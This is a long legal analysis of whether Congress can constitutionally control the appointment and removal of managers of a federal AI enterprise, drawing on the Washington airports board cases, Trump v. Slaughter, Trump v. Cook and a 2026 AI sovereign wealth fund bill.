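According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Metropolitan Washington Airports Act Amendments of 1991* (1991), the airport authority's directors had to appoint four members from a list supplied by the Speaker of the House and four from one supplied by the President pro tempore of the Senate. They chose the ninth alternately from the two lists. The directors could ask for more names, but the leaders did not have to offer more names than vacancies. The directors could remove a member for cause by a two-thirds vote.

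Members needed experience in aviation and in dealing with the needs of airport users. They also had to use the two airports frequently and be registered to vote somewhere other than Maryland, Virginia or the District of Columbia. Few people outside Congress met these requirements. Of the nine people the directors chose, eight were members of Congress who sat on committees that dealt with air transport and had served on the old board. The ninth was a former Secretary of Transportation.

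The directors could not keep the leaders' candidates out by leaving the seats empty. The 1991 law suspended the authority's main powers until the directors had filled all nine seats. If more than four seats later fell vacant and the leaders had supplied names for them, the authority would lose those powers again. Congress also kept the clause that disabled the authority if a court stopped the board from working.

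The new board reviewed more decisions than the old one. The directors still had to submit budgets, bonds, regulations, master plans and the choice of chief executive, and now they also had to submit most contracts, terminal designs and land deals.

### Thirty days, then sixty

Some of the review periods ran in legislative days. These left out weekends, holidays and any day on which neither house was sitting because of a final adjournment or a recess of more than three days. A decision went through the following steps:

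1. The directors submitted the decision to the board, which had 30 calendar days or 10 legislative days to respond, whichever was longer.
2. If the board made no recommendation in that time, or announced earlier that it would make none, the decision could take effect.
3. If the board made a recommendation and the directors adopted it, the revised decision could take effect immediately.
4. If the directors refused, they had to send Congress the decision, the recommendation and their written response, and then wait 60 legislative days. The decision could take effect after that unless Congress had passed a joint resolution against it.

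The last step complied with *INS v. Chadha* because only a joint resolution could stop the decision. The law also sped up consideration of such resolutions. If a committee had not acted on one after 20 days, a supporter could move to remove it from the committee, and the Senate could debate it for no more than ten hours.

Sixty weekdays take twelve weeks even if Congress never goes into recess. Judge James Buckley, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, put the wait at three to six months. He mentioned another case in which 30 legislative days had lasted 54 calendar days.

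### Why the board was still an agent of Congress

President George H. W. Bush signed the law on December 18, 1991, but restated his administration's view that the board would violate the Appointments Clause. He said the courts would now resolve the matter. John Hechinger, Craig Baab and the neighbours' group that had won the first case sued again. The federal government, which had defended the original board, now supported them.

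In *Hechinger v. Metro. Washington Airports Authority* (1994), Judge Joyce Hens Green of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the challengers. She thought Congress had made only a superficial change by replacing a board of congressional officials with one that congressional officials selected. The airport authority appealed to the D.C. Circuit and lost.

The Supreme Court had called the old board's all-congressional membership the most significant sign that it was an agent of Congress, so Buckley had to explain why the board was still an agent without that requirement. He looked at how the law worked in practice, starting with the qualifications and the eight legislators. He also saw no reason to count the board's review period in legislative days except to suit members of Congress, who would be away on the days that didn't count. A board of independent aviation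 experts could have met during a recess.

Buckley gave the lists particular weight because the directors could "never go outside" them. He acknowledged that the directors could request more names, but had "little doubt who would win a test of wills", because the authority lost its powers if too many seats stayed empty. The directors' right to remove a member for cause did not change his conclusion, and it would have given them little independence in any case, because a replacement also had to come from the leaders' lists.

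### Coercion by delay

The authority mainly argued that the board only gave advice and influenced the directors just as congressional hearings and budgets influence any agency. Buckley accepted that Congress may exert enormous influence in those ways, but he distinguished persuasion from coercion. The board could decide, case by case, whether the directors acted immediately or waited for months.

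Airports sign contracts, sell bonds and adopt budgets on a schedule. The authority's general manager had told the court that interruptions could cost millions of dollars and affect public safety. The directors therefore had a strong reason to tailor their proposals to the board before submitting them. The board could also hold up an urgent contract until the directors gave in on something unrelated. Buckley did not suggest that the board had ever done so, but the potential for pressure was enough, as it had been in *Bowsher v. Synar*.

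The example corporation might face the same pressure over a computing contract. Its supplier offers a price that is good for 60 days, and on day 30 a board like the 1991 one recommends buying half as much. The directors can accept the recommendation and sign at once. If they refuse, they must wait at least twelve more weeks, and the offer will expire before then. In practice, the board has decided how much computing power the corporation buys, although Congress has not voted and may never have intended to.

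The authority compared its position to a report-and-wait provision, under which a decision must be reported to Congress and takes effect after a set period unless a law stops it. Courts accept such provisions. The Supreme Court approved one for the federal rules of civil procedure in 1941, and a 1987 case involved another for regulations by the Secretary of Labor. Hechinger conceded that Congress could have made all of the directors' proposals wait.

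Buckley explained that concession by saying that an automatic delay has a neutral effect on the people making the decision, even though delaying every contract would hurt the airports more than delaying a few. They wait just as long whatever they propose, so they have nothing to gain by pleasing anyone. Under the 1991 law, the directors could start sooner by agreeing with the board.

The answer is partly persuasive, but automatic delay is not completely neutral either, because an official who expects Congress to disapprove a proposal may change it in advance. However, Congress can disapprove a proposal only by passing a law, whereas the board could delay one for months by making a recommendation.

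The authority also cited the bid-protest cases, *Ameron* and *Lear Siegler*, but Buckley found the airport board more powerful than the Comptroller General in two respects. The board reviewed the directors' decisions without waiting for an outsider to complain, and the directors, unlike an agency facing a bid protest, could not override the delay in an emergency.

Buckley based his decision on the combined effect of the board's powers, although he said that the power to delay was the deciding factor. He therefore left it uncertain whether a board with members chosen from the same lists, but without the power to delay, would be constitutional.

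### The Appointments Clause ruling that nobody reviewed

Judge Green gave a second reason for striking down the board. She held that its members exercised significant federal authority, and that the Appointments Clause does not allow airport directors to appoint such people from lists written by congressional leaders. The D.C. Circuit agreed with her first reason and did not address the second. Her ruling on the Clause is therefore only a trial judge's decision, which does not bind other courts.

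It would also be a weak precedent against lists even if it did. The directors were not the President, a court or the head of a federal department, so they could not have appointed federal officers even if they had been free to choose anyone. Green did not have to consider what would happen if the President chose from a list and the Senate confirmed his choice, which is the arrangement Congress would be most likely to try at a federal AI enterprise.

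### What became of the board

The disabling clause took effect as soon as Green ruled, on January 31, 1994. Without the board's review, the authority could not go ahead with many pending building projects and a large concession contract. Green at first refused to postpone her judgment, then suspended it for 75 days. She declined to suspend it indefinitely because the authority would then have had no incentive to seek a quick appeal or a new law.

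Some legislators wanted to keep a congressional board anyway. CNS Maryland's *Locals Battle for Control of Washington National* (1995) reported that a House transportation subcommittee had approved a bill to retain an advisory board. Four members of Congress from the area denounced it, and Representative Connie Morella of Maryland complained that no other airport suffered such "micro-management by Congress".

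Congress finally terminated the Board of Review in 1996 with *Public Law 104-264*. According to Cook's *Legislation Keeps D.C. Airport Work On Track*, the court ruling had hampered the authority by then, and the new law allowed the renovation of National and the expansion of Dulles to continue.

The directors now run the airports without a congressional board above them. In *Kerpen v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (2018), the Fourth Circuit noted that the President appoints three of the seventeen directors, and Virginia, Maryland and the District appoint the rest. The court held that the authority was not a federal entity, because Virginia and the District had created it and the President's three appointees could influence it but not control it. The example corporation could not avoid the Appointments Clause on this ground, because Congress would create it and federal appointees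 would fill its whole board.

### Lists that bind and lists that advise

Many federal laws provide for lists of candidates, and most of them leave the President free to choose someone who is not on the list. When the post of Comptroller General is vacant, a commission of congressional leaders and senior committee members recommends at least three people. The President may ask for more names, and the statute does not require him to nominate one of them.

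The United States Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for criminal sentences, has seven voting members. At least three must be federal judges, whom the President selects after considering six names from the Judicial Conference, the judges' policy-making body. The Supreme Court upheld the Commission in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). That decision offers little support for a mandatory list from Congress, because the President only has to consider the names and they come from judges.

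Congress went further in 2016, when it created a board to supervise Puerto Rico's finances. The President appoints all seven members. He chooses six from lists submitted by the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the minority leaders of both houses, and the seventh at his own discretion. He may fill any of the six seats with someone who isn't on the lists, but only then does the appointment require Senate confirmation. President Obama filled the six seats from the lists, and all seven members took office without Senate confirmation.

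Creditors of Puerto Rico challenged those appointments, and in 2019 a federal appeals court agreed that the members were principal officers who needed Senate consent. The Supreme Court reversed in *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Aurelius Investment* (2020). It held that the Appointments Clause covers federal officers even when they work in a territory. But it concluded that these members were not officers of the United States, because they had primarily local duties, such as overseeing Puerto Rico's budget and representing it in bankruptcy.

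In *Aurelius*, the Court did not decide whether Congress could use such lists for people covered by the Clause, because the Clause did not apply to the members. The example corporation's directors would make safety rules for users across the country, so they could not rely on the exception for local duties.

| Body | Who supplies the names | Can the appointing authority go outside the list? | What courts decided about the list |
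|---|---|---|---|
| Airport Board of Review, 1991 | Speaker and President pro tempore | No | It helped to make the board an agent of Congress |
| Comptroller General | Commission of congressional leaders and committee members | Yes | Not whether Congress could make it binding |
| Sentencing Commission | Judicial Conference | Yes | *Mistretta* upheld the Commission without settling the question of binding lists |
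| Puerto Rico oversight board | Four congressional leaders | Yes, with Senate consent | *Aurelius* did not reach the question |

### The executive branch's objection

Presidents have opposed mandatory lists for decades. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Common Legislative Encroachments On Executive Branch Authority* (1989) called lists from the Speaker and the President pro tempore an "unconstitutional attempt to share in the appointment authority". It quoted an opinion Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that year, joined by two other justices, which said the Appointments Clause gives Congress no role in choosing the nominee. A footnote added that anyone empowered to draft a binding list would exercise significant authority, and so would also have to be an officer.

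The 1989 memorandum claimed broad power for the President and also condemned rules that reserve seats on a commission for members of a particular party, although party-balance rules are common in federal law. In May 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel replaced it with *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress*, which took a narrower view of who counts as an officer. An officer must hold a position of federal employment, and exercising significant authority is not enough. This weakens the footnote about people who draft lists, but it does not answer the main objection, that Congress is taking part in the President's choice.

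The executive branch kept making that objection. The Department of Justice's *Presidential Signing Statements* (2007), testimony to a House committee, said that each of the previous four Presidents had objected to undue restrictions on the pool of candidates. Bill Clinton did so in 1999, when a banking law required him to make certain appointments from a list provided by an association of state insurance regulators. George W. Bush objected to lists in a 2005 transport law. Both said they would treat the names as recommendations.

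This has made the dispute less visible. The Department of Justice explained that a President who reads a mandatory list as advice is still free to follow it, and that Presidents commonly do. Congress then gets a candidate it suggested, and nobody has a reason to sue. These statements are evidence of how the executive branch understands its own powers, but they do not bind the courts, as the testimony acknowledged.

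### The case for binding lists

Defenders of congressional lists can argue from Congress's power to set qualifications. Congress may require a director to have experience in machine learning, which rules out almost everyone in the country. A list of thirty experts might leave the President as much choice as a demanding set of qualifications would, so if the qualifications are lawful, the list may be too.

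Some historical practice supports the use of such lists. In his dissent in *Myers v. United States* (1926), Justice Louis Brandeis collected dozens of laws that had narrowed the President's choice of appointees, including some that confined him to a few people named by others. For example, three of the nine members of the Railroad Labor Board, created in 1920, came from nominees of the railroad workers and three from nominees of the railroad companies. Congress, with the President's signature, had decided that a board settling labour disputes needed members whom both sides trusted.

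Chief Justice William Howard Taft, who wrote for the majority in *Myers*, also accepted that Congress could set qualifications, as long as they did not narrow the choice so far as to be "in effect legislative designation". A list with one name for each seat plainly fails that test. But the test depends on how much choice remains, so a defender of congressional lists could argue that a long one passes.

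The railroad example is an imperfect comparison because its nominees came from private groups, and the names at issue here come from Congress. Anyone who meets a set of qualifications is eligible, even someone the Speaker dislikes, but a list lets the Speaker exclude a qualified person for any reason, without explanation. In a 2007 opinion for the Office of Legal Counsel, Steven Bradbury cited a related observation in *Buckley v. Valeo* that the Court, in earlier decisions allowing limits on the President's removal power, had been careful not to suggest that Congress could infringe his power to appoint.

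The Senate can reject any nominee, but this is a weak reason to treat a list as mere advance notice of who would be acceptable. The argument works poorly for the Speaker, since the House has no vote on confirmation. It is not much better for a Senate leader, who cannot give or withhold consent on behalf of the other senators.

The objection to Congress's involvement is therefore stronger than the argument from qualifications, and a court would probably strike down a binding list from congressional leaders for any post that the Appointments Clause covers. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether such a list is valid for officers whom the President appoints. In the 1991 airport case, it treated the list as one of several pieces of evidence that Congress controlled the board, and the D.C. Circuit did the same three years later.

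### Names for the example corporation's directors

Whether a list would be constitutional at the example corporation depends mostly on its wording. If the Speaker sends the President seven names for seven seats and the President must appoint them, the Speaker has chosen the board, which *Buckley v. Valeo* forbids. If the Speaker sends 35 names and the President must choose seven of them, the President has a real choice but cannot consider anyone else. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that arrangement is allowed, and the Justice Department would object to it.

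A customer who lost access to a model could then argue that the directors held office unlawfully. If the President had announced when he signed the law that he regarded the list as advice, the directors would cite that announcement to show that he had chosen freely. Their defence would be stronger if he had appointed someone from outside the list to another seat. A court could still read "must" as mandatory.

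Congress can avoid the lawsuit by requiring the President only to consider the 35 names, as he does with the names for Comptroller General. The list would still influence his choice, because the Senate has to confirm all seven directors, and senators could ask a nominee from outside the list why the President had passed over everyone on it.

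## Trump v. Slaughter: shielding managers from the President

Congress cannot appoint the managers of a federal agency that carries out the law, and *Bowsher v. Synar* bars it from keeping a power to dismiss them. For more than a century, Congress instead restricted the President's power to dismiss them, usually through a for-cause protection, a statutory rule that lets the President remove an official only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that practice for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026.

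For-cause protection strengthened Congress even though it gave Congress no vote on anyone's dismissal. An official who doesn't have to please the President still needs money from Congress and has to face its committees. In 2001 Elena Kagan, then a law professor, wrote that insulating an agency from the President tends to increase Congress's own authority over it. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted her in *Slaughter* as a reason to reject such protection, and Kagan, by then a justice, dissented.

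Suppose the example corporation's statute gives its seven directors seven-year terms and lets the President dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The President wants a new model released before an election, and four directors vote to delay it for more tests. Before *Slaughter*, those four could have expected to keep their seats, because disagreeing with the President is not one of the three grounds.

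### *Humphrey's Executor*

Congress used those three grounds in 1887 for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, and in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. President Franklin Roosevelt tested the FTC commissioners' protection by dismissing William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

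The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Justice George Sutherland accepted that the President could dismiss "purely executive" officers. But he described the FTC's work as partly like legislating and partly like judging, and concluded that it exercised "no part of the executive power". Seven years earlier, in *Springer*, he had called voting a coal company's shares an executive act. Prosecuting companies for unfair competition seems no less executive.

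Within weeks of the ruling, the House relied on it to add the same kind of protection to a bill creating the National Labor Relations Board. Dozens of agencies now have such protection.

### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

President Trump appointed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018. In March 2025, during her second term, he dismissed her and the other Democratic commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

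A trial judge ordered her reinstatement, and the D.C. Circuit left the order in force because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld the clause that protected her. The Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case before the appeals court decided the appeal.

Roberts began his majority opinion with Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one President. The President cannot carry out every law alone, so he needs assistants. Roberts reasoned that the President must be able to dismiss them if the public is to hold him responsible for what they do. He found the same view in the First Congress's 1789 debate about removing the Secretary of Foreign Affairs, and in *Myers v. United States*.

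He then pointed to three FTC powers that earlier decisions had classed as executive. The FTC issues rules with the force of law, decides cases against businesses in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court for penalties that have run into billions of dollars. He wrote that when an agency "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power". All that remained of *Humphrey's Executor* was the observation that an agency with no executive power need not be under the President's control, and the Court overruled whatever else might have been left of it.

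### The dissent and the debate of 1789

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that impeachment is the only form of removal the Constitution mentions. Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to dismiss officials, so she doubted that the framers understood executive power to include an unlimited right to dismiss them. Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had built agencies like the FTC over 140 years.

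The two sides disagreed most sharply about the House's 1789 debate on removal. Sotomayor argued that the House had debated only whether the President needed the Senate's consent to dismiss an officer. Denying the Senate a role in removals, she reasoned, did not settle whether Congress could limit the grounds for them, and *Bowsher* had treated the two issues as separate. Roberts thought they were "one and the same". He reasoned that if the Constitution gives the President the removal power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict the pardon power.

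Sotomayor's account of the debate is more convincing. The resulting law only specified who would keep the department's papers if the President removed the Secretary, which implies that he can do so without specifying the grounds. But her position also has a gap, because she defended the result of *Humphrey's Executor* without claiming that the FTC exercises no executive power, the premise of the 1935 decision.

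Roberts also asked what would stop Congress from giving the same protection to the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor replied that Congress had not done so in the ninety years it supposedly could have, and that courts could still step in if a law kept the President from performing his constitutional duties. Her answer is reasonable as an account of how Congress behaves, but it leaves the limit on Congress's power vague.

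### Control of a board that keeps its powers

A court that strikes down a for-cause protection must decide what happens to the rest of the statute. Roberts noted that in earlier cases the Court had removed only the invalid protection and left the agency in place. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the majority did not decide this question for the FTC. If a court followed the earlier cases for the example corporation, the directors would keep all their authority over budgets, safety rules and releases, but the President could dismiss any director who used it in a way he disliked.

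Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about this result. Congress may have given agencies broad powers only because it believed the President would not control them. To take those powers back, Congress must pass a law, which a President who benefits from them is likely to veto. Because overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses, Congress might need that much support to recover powers it granted by a simple majority.

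Congress is in a better position with a federal AI enterprise that does not yet exist, because it can decide how much power to grant on the assumption that the President will control the board. It could, for example, write the main safety tests into the statute instead of leaving them to the directors.

Reserving some seats for the other party would add little protection. Sotomayor observed that a President can get around this by dismissing every member from that party. When the Court ruled, the FTC was down to two commissioners, both Republicans. At the example corporation, a President could dismiss three opposition directors and leave their seats empty. Congress can discourage this with quorum and voting rules.

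### *Trump v. Cook* and the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from immediate dismissal. President Trump had written to her in August 2025 that he had reason to believe she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, and that he was removing her. A trial judge's injunction kept her in office while she sued.

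The justices refused, 5 to 4, to suspend the injunction. Roberts again wrote for the majority, this time joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. According to Paul, Weiss, he held that "cause" under the Federal Reserve's statute must imply unfitness for the post. The President also had to explain his evidence to Cook and give her a way and a deadline to respond.

That would have been enough to keep her in office for the time being, but Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that her protection was unconstitutional. Roberts answered that Congress had designed the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, to work independently of the President, because the founders knew the damage that even a suspicion of political interference with money could do. The Federal Reserve is more powerful than either bank was, but Roberts thought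 it followed the same principle. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* interprets this as a holding that the governors' protection is constitutional. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the Court should not have settled such a large question on a request for temporary relief.

The Court had raised the possibility of such an exception in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020). It returned to the idea in a 2025 order, calling the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Kagan replied that the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same foundations as that of other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor asked how closely an agency must resemble the old banks and what happens when Congress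 gives it new work. The Federal Reserve, for example, can now seek penalties of up to $1 million a day.

### Could the example corporation claim the same exception?

A defender of the example corporation's board would start with the danger of political control. A President who directed a widely used AI model could tilt its answers before an election or deny it to companies that had criticized him. The public might distrust the model merely because it suspected such interference, just as it might distrust a central bank. The two early banks also slightly resemble the corporation, since Congress chartered them and they did business with customers.

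However, the Court tied its exception to monetary policy and to an institution with roots in the 1790s, and no comparable tradition exists for AI developers. If a serious risk of political misuse were enough to justify an exception, the FTC would have qualified too, since a President can use an antitrust investigation to punish a company. The majority recognized that risk and still put the agency under the President's control.

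The banks' boards also differed from the example corporation's. Private stockholders controlled the First Bank's directors, and the President could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25. A seven-member board in the same proportion would have one or two directors under the President, with private shareholders electing the rest. Such a corporation would have a better claim to the banks' tradition, but the government would no longer control a majority of its board, so it would probably be a private company under *Lebron*. Congress would have kept the President out largely by giving up federal control. The analogy therefore does little to help a corporation whose directors are all federal appointees, and a for-cause clause in a 2026 AI bill has the same problem.

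### A corporation that regulates no one

The example corporation writes safety rules that bind outside users, so *Slaughter* clearly applies to it. Congress might try to avoid the ruling by taking that power away. If the corporation only trained and sold models, it would issue no rules, hold no hearings and bring no enforcement suits, and anyone who disliked its terms could buy a model elsewhere.

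The opinion gives some support to the view that the President need not control such a body. All three powers that Roberts identified at the FTC were powers to make private parties obey the law, and his definition refers to a mandate carried out "against private parties". He also wrote that some offices Congress creates have no executive or sovereign power. He named the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University as examples of bodies that Congress had chartered. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had made a similar argument in *Springer* when he called coal mining a private business, whoever owned the shares.

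But Roberts said only that an agency acting against private parties exercises executive power, not that every other agency lacks it, and he expressly declined to define the limits of that power. *Myers*, which he treated as the leading case, was about the postmaster of Portland, Oregon. A postmaster mostly runs a service that people pay to use, yet Slaughter herself conceded that the President must be able to dismiss one at will.

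The majority's treatment of two early federal boards also suggests that a body need not be a regulator to be under the President's control. Sotomayor cited the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed the national debt, and the Mint Board as examples of independence, because the Chief Justice sat on both. Neither was a regulator in the modern sense. If that had put them outside the President's control, Roberts could have said so. Instead he argued that the President could have removed the Chief Justice from either board, though not from the Court.

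The chartered bodies are also a poor match. The government does not own Georgetown University or appoint its directors. At the example corporation, federal appointees would spend public money and manage public property, which *Springer* treated as executive work. They would also have to interpret their statute. If Congress told them to sell only to "trustworthy" buyers, they would decide which companies met that test, and their decision would affect a rejected company much as a regulation would. The more instructions Congress gave the directors, the more their work would consist of carrying out its laws.

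A court would therefore probably let the President dismiss the directors even if the corporation only trained and sold models. This is less certain than it would be for a regulator, because the justices have not yet applied *Slaughter* to a federal body whose main work is commercial. Congress would take a considerable risk if it gave up the power to make safety rules in the hope of keeping the board independent.

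### The chief executive and the engineers

*Slaughter* concerned principal officers. The example corporation's chief executive is an inferior officer, since the board appoints her and can overrule her. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to protect some inferior officers from removal, first in 1886. The Congressional Research Service notes that the *Slaughter* majority did not expressly address inferior officers. The majority's reasoning may still apply to them, because Roberts described a chain of responsibility running from the lowest officers up to the President.

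Congress might therefore let the board dismiss the chief executive only for cause. This restriction may not be valid, because the Court had previously described the exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role, and a chief executive who decides on model releases regularly makes policy. Even if valid, it would protect the chief executive little, because the President could replace the directors with people willing to find a cause.

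Protection for staff engineers has more support in existing law, since civil service rules have long restricted the dismissal of ordinary employees, but even that protection is in some doubt. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the President direct control over nearly all federal employees. If courts read it that way, an engineer could be fired for reporting a failed safety test that embarrassed the White House.

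### Moving the corporation to the legislative branch

If the President must control executive agencies, Congress might declare that the corporation is not an executive agency and place it in the legislative branch, alongside the Library of Congress and the Government Accountability Office. Roberts left some room for this when he wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) suggests that the President's power to dismiss at will may not extend to legislative-branch agencies. The opinion does not mention legislative-branch agencies, and the only traditional exception it describes is the Federal Reserve.

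A legislative agency, however, may do only legislative work. It may investigate and report under *Buckley*, but *Bowsher* bars it from executing the law. If Congress controlled the corporation's managers, they could not issue binding safety rules or decide which companies may use the models. They could train a model to help committees analyse bills, or test other developers' models and publish the results. Such a corporation might be worth having, but it would be a research office for Congress rather than a federal AI developer serving the public.

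### *Perlmutter* and the Library of Congress

The Library of Congress is an apparent exception to this restriction. It belongs to the legislative branch, yet it issues copyright regulations that bind private parties. It can do so because the President, rather than Congress, chooses the Librarian of Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. The Librarian then appoints the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office and advises Congress on copyright law. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit treated the Library as part of the executive branch when it does copyright work, noting that the President could remove the Librarian at will.

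In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. Two days later he dismissed the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, whose office had just released a draft report on using copyrighted works to train AI. He named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a lawfully appointed Librarian could dismiss her and that Blanche had not been lawfully appointed.

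Judge Timothy Kelly refused that July to restore her to her post while the case continued, because she had not shown that she would suffer irreparable harm. In September a D.C. Circuit panel disagreed, 2–1, and ordered officials not to interfere with her work during her appeal. The majority thought the President probably had no authority to dismiss the Register himself. It also thought Blanche's appointment was probably unlawful, because the federal law on temporary replacements covers executive agencies and the Library is not one. Judge Justin Walker dissented, arguing that the Register exercises executive power.

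The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the panel's order. In January 2026 the justices put off a decision until they had ruled in *Slaughter* and *Cook*, which left Perlmutter in office at that point. Neither ruling directly resolves her case. *Slaughter* helps the government because her office carries out a statute that affects private parties. Her best reply is that she claims only that the President must act through a lawful Librarian, not that she is protected from every superior.

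Suppose Congress modeled the example corporation on the Library of Congress. The President would nominate a single head, who would appoint the other managers. If the D.C. Circuit panel's reasoning holds, the President could dismiss the head but could not install a temporary replacement of his own choice or dismiss the managers himself. He would have to wait until the Senate confirmed a new head, which would give senators some leverage and the managers some time. If the panel's reasoning does not hold, placing the corporation in the legislative branch would gain Congress almost nothing.

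Even the favourable result might not apply to the managers of an AI enterprise, because the panel stressed that the Register advises Congress, which could hardly be the main job of someone who runs an AI developer. The protection would also be temporary, because a new head could dismiss the managers immediately.

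## The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act: a 2026 bill tested against the cases

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S. 4825, on June 18, 2026, eleven days before the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The bill would give the federal government half the stock of large AI companies and have a seven-member commission vote the shares. Congressional leaders would supply the candidates for all seven seats, and the President could dismiss a commissioner only for cause.

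### How the government would get half the stock

Under the U.S. Senate's text, companies would pay a tax in new stock instead of money, issuing shares to the Treasury until the government held 50% of every class. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right policy group, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100. The existing shareholders would keep their shares but own only half the company. If the company later issued ten shares to its employees, it would owe the government ten more.

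The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that the stock would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year would give everyone in the country more than $1,000.

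The stock would go into a fund under a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The seven-member commission would be the largest shareholder in many companies, whereas the example corporation's directors run only one. The commissioners would vote the stock to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would also place representatives on each company's board, and shareholders could not sue those representatives for putting these goals ahead of profit.

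The commissioners would be officers of the United States, so the Appointments Clause would apply to them. The bill pays them by the day, which suggests part-time work, but each would hold a five-year post and help vote trillions of dollars of public property. *Springer* treated that kind of work as executive.

### Do nomination and Senate consent cure the lists?

The President would nominate each commissioner from a list, and the Senate would vote on the nominee. The lists would come from two people:

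- **The Senate majority leader** would supply names for the chair, a labour representative, an AI expert, and a representative of public safety or national security.
- **The Speaker of the House** would supply names for the vice-chair, an experienced manager of a pension or similar fund, and a privacy expert.

Sanders's office describes the candidates as "bipartisan names provided by Congress", but the bill does not require the names to be bipartisan. For five of the seats, the leader must consult the chair and the senior minority member of a committee, but can ignore their advice. No more than four commissioners may belong to one party, yet the same party can write every list of candidates. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will be able to do so from January 2027 because they won both houses in November. Hakeem Jeffries is set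 to become Speaker, and Chuck Schumer will lead the Senate majority.

A defender of the lists would point out that the bill keeps both steps in the Appointments Clause, presidential nomination and Senate consent. Local directors chose the review board for the Washington airports without either step. Congress would also have little control over sitting commissioners, since only the President could dismiss them outside impeachment. A court would therefore have less reason to call them agents of Congress than the court had in *Hechinger*.

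That is a good answer to the charge that Congress would control sitting commissioners, but the lists let Congress help choose them. The bill sets no minimum number of names and gives the President no right to ask for more, so a leader could send a single name and the President would have thirty days to nominate that person.

Senate consent does not fix this, because senators vote only after someone has chosen a nominee. *Buckley v. Valeo* rejected even the President's own choices for the election commission, because the House had to confirm them too. The Speaker's lists would come before the nomination, whereas House confirmation came after it, but the effect would be similar because the Speaker could block any candidate by leaving the name off.

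The comparison between lists and qualifications is also weaker here because the chair and vice-chair need no particular experience. Congress could present a list as a way of finding suitable people for a seat that calls for experience with privacy or pension funds, but the lists for chair and vice-chair would mostly reflect whom the leaders wanted. A court would almost certainly reject a one-name list, and would probably reject any rule that confined the President to the leaders' names.

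Even if the lists were valid, they could stop the Commission from working. The bill gives the leaders no deadline for sending them. A Speaker who opposed the fund could send no list, and three seats would stay empty. The bill also has no quorum rule, so it is unclear whether the other four commissioners could vote the stock.

### The for-cause clause after *Slaughter*

The bill copies the three grounds for dismissal that failed to protect Rebecca Slaughter at the Federal Trade Commission.

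The clause's one respectable defence is that the Commission would regulate nobody. The Treasury would write the tax rules, the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the separation of businesses, and the commissioners would vote stock as any large shareholder does. The *Slaughter* majority did not say whether a body like that exercises executive power. But unlike ordinary shareholders, who vote in their own interest, the commissioners would vote to advance five goals that Congress had chosen. That looks much more like executing a law, so the clause would probably fail.

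If it did, the President could dismiss all seven commissioners. The leaders' lists would still limit his choice of replacements, because the bill applies the conditions for the original appointments to every vacancy. If a court struck down the lists as well, he could nominate anyone the Senate would confirm. A President with a friendly Senate would then control half the votes in every large American AI company, although Sanders wanted the public to have that power.

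The five goals would do little to restrain such a President. His commissioners could oppose a new data centre to protect the environment or support it to keep the company solvent. Congress would also have less influence over the Commission's budget than over most agencies', because the Commission would pay its costs from the fund rather than from annual appropriations.

### Can a commission inside the Treasury appoint officers?

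The bill establishes the Commission "within the Department of Treasury". This placement affects whether the commissioners can appoint inferior officers, as the head of a department can, but not how the commissioners are appointed. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a department must be a freestanding part of the executive branch, not contained within another part. The Court treated the Securities and Exchange Commission as a department and its commissioners, acting together, as the department's head.

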